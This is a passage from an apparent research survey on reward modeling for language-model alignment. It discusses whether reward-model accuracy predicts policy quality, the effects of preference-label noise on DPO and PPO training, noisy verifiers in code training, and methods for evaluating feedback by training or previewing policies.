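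*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also shows the gap between selection and training. Three of its reward models did about equally well in best-of-n selection, but two of them soon made the policy worse during PPO.

Later studies found even weaker correlations for reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, and the correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also tried a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a misranking if the worse reply scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the results better, but it still gives Model 1 and Model 2 the same score. If the policy writes all ten replies equally often and Model 1's scores are close to the true values, every reply involved in its mistakes scores above average, so both models still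 have 80% accuracy. A measure that distinguishes them has to take into account which replies are acceptable.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that explain their judgements, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The models' accuracies were within one point of each other on three benchmarks, but a Qwen3-8B policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. One possible reason is that RRM-32B more often made the correct judgement with an explanation that failed to match the reference explanation. This happened in 59% of its correct judgements on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. If a judge picks the kinder reply because it has bullet points, the label is correct, but the policy learns to write bullet points.

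This comparison has two weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro compiled the reference explanations and also judged the matches, so it may have rejected valid reasons that differed from its own. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which could account for part of its success.

Benchmarks seem to predict policy performance better when they resemble the intended use. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation among policies trained with 17 reward models, while accuracy on a benchmark closer to the task explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests individual users' preferences, also reports a higher correlation with policy performance than other benchmarks.

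### Training policies on noisy labels

Researchers can also measure how the final policy changes as they add wrong labels, without measuring reward-model accuracy. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) did this for summaries and chatbot replies in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They took the correct labels from a large reward model and made between 5% and 50% of them wrong. They then trained a smaller model with DPO and measured how often its outputs beat those of the starting model.

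| Share of wrong labels | Effect on the win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Below 30% | Each 10 extra points of noise cost less than 10 points |
| Above 40% | 10 extra points of noise could cost 20 to 30 points |
| 45% | Still above 50%, so training helped |
| 50% | Below 50%, so training did harm |

Gao and colleagues found that random flips did about as much harm as noise that fell mostly on close pairs. This seems to contradict the idea that mistakes between similar options matter less, but win rate, like comparison accuracy, counts small and large losses equally. The simulated annotators also often misjudged clear pairs, because the researchers had to make them very unreliable to reach high error rates.

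They estimate the noise in commonly used preference data at 20–40%, close to the level where the harm starts to grow quickly. If much of that noise is disagreement between acceptable answers, real datasets are further from that level than the estimate implies.

Label noise can do more damage when the policy learns from a separate reward model instead of directly from the labels. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy trained with PPO won 74.3% of comparisons when the reward model had clean labels and 48.7% when 30% of the labels were flipped. With the noisy reward model, quality declined late in training as the policy moved further from its starting point. In Wu's experiment, which used different models and data, flipping the same share of labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 4.5 points. A modest drop in reward model accuracy may therefore lead to a much larger drop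 in the policy's quality.

All these experiments added artificial errors. *RLTHF* (2025) instead reversed the existing human labels that a model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of summary comparisons. On both datasets, DPO produced a better policy with the reversed labels than with the originals. This suggests the model corrected more mistakes than it introduced, but it could also have replaced varied human tastes with one consistent preference, which is easier to learn. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that PPO was more stable when reward-model training gave less influence to ambiguous as well as incorrect preferences.

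In experiments, training with automatic checks, such as tests of computer code, appears to tolerate much more noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added errors to the rewards used to train a model to program. The model's average result stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free result at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. They warn that the true losses could be larger because the estimates are uncertain, and that the results don't establish a general threshold. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the wider claim that such training is robust.

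Even if the claim is right, it may not apply to human feedback. Plesner and colleagues resampled the errors during training, so an output that benefited from a mistake once would not keep benefiting. But a reward model that has learned a mistake repeats it whenever the policy writes that output. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether noise only slows learning or also changes the final policy. Errors that average out are more likely to affect the speed of learning, while a repeated error like Model 2's can change the final policy.

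### Training a learner as the test

The most direct way to test whether feedback is useful is to train a learner on it, as Cederborg and colleagues did with Pac-Man. In this test, a mistake between two good actions counts against the feedback only if it affects the learner. The test can also reveal harm from a single bad label that barely changes the proportion of correct labels.

The result applies to a particular learner, algorithm and task. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model. A reward model may also work well for best-of-n selection but fail with PPO. In Sahni and colleagues' grids, changing only the learner's starting position reversed the ranking of the teachers. Showing that one group's feedback is better therefore requires evidence from more than one kind of learner.

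The amount of training required limits how often researchers can do this. Shang and colleagues' main comparison took 156 training runs, since they trained four language models with 13 reward models three times each. Testing annotators individually would be harder still, because one person rarely provides enough labels to train a language model. Researchers also can't tell from a bad result alone whether the fault lies in the reward model or in the training of the policy, as Wen and colleagues point out.

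Hamidieh and colleagues propose a cheaper preview. They start with several policies that have already been trained from the same model on different rewards. For a new reward, they score a small sample of replies and use regression to find a weight α for each existing policy. The predicted policy then chooses each token according to

log probability = starting model's log probability + Σ α × (trained policy's log probability − starting model's log probability),

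after rescaling. When the new reward was a combination of the old ones, this recovered most of the improvement that real training gave. A separate coverage score measures how well the existing policies can represent the new reward, so a developer can tell when to train a policy instead. Most of the language-model tests used a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The method could help to compare reward models from two groups of annotators, but it would miss preferences unlike any that the existing policies have learned.

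Evaluating a policy, whether real or predicted, requires a judge, which can reintroduce the problem of a single reference answer. Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues both used ArmoRM as the true reward. Suppose such a judge scores metaphors that call time a river slightly higher than those that call it a weaver. A policy trained by people who prefer the weaver metaphors could lose nearly every comparison even if all its metaphors were good. Reporting the average loss in value and the share of unacceptable replies alongside the win rate would show whether the losing policy is worse by more than the tolerance.
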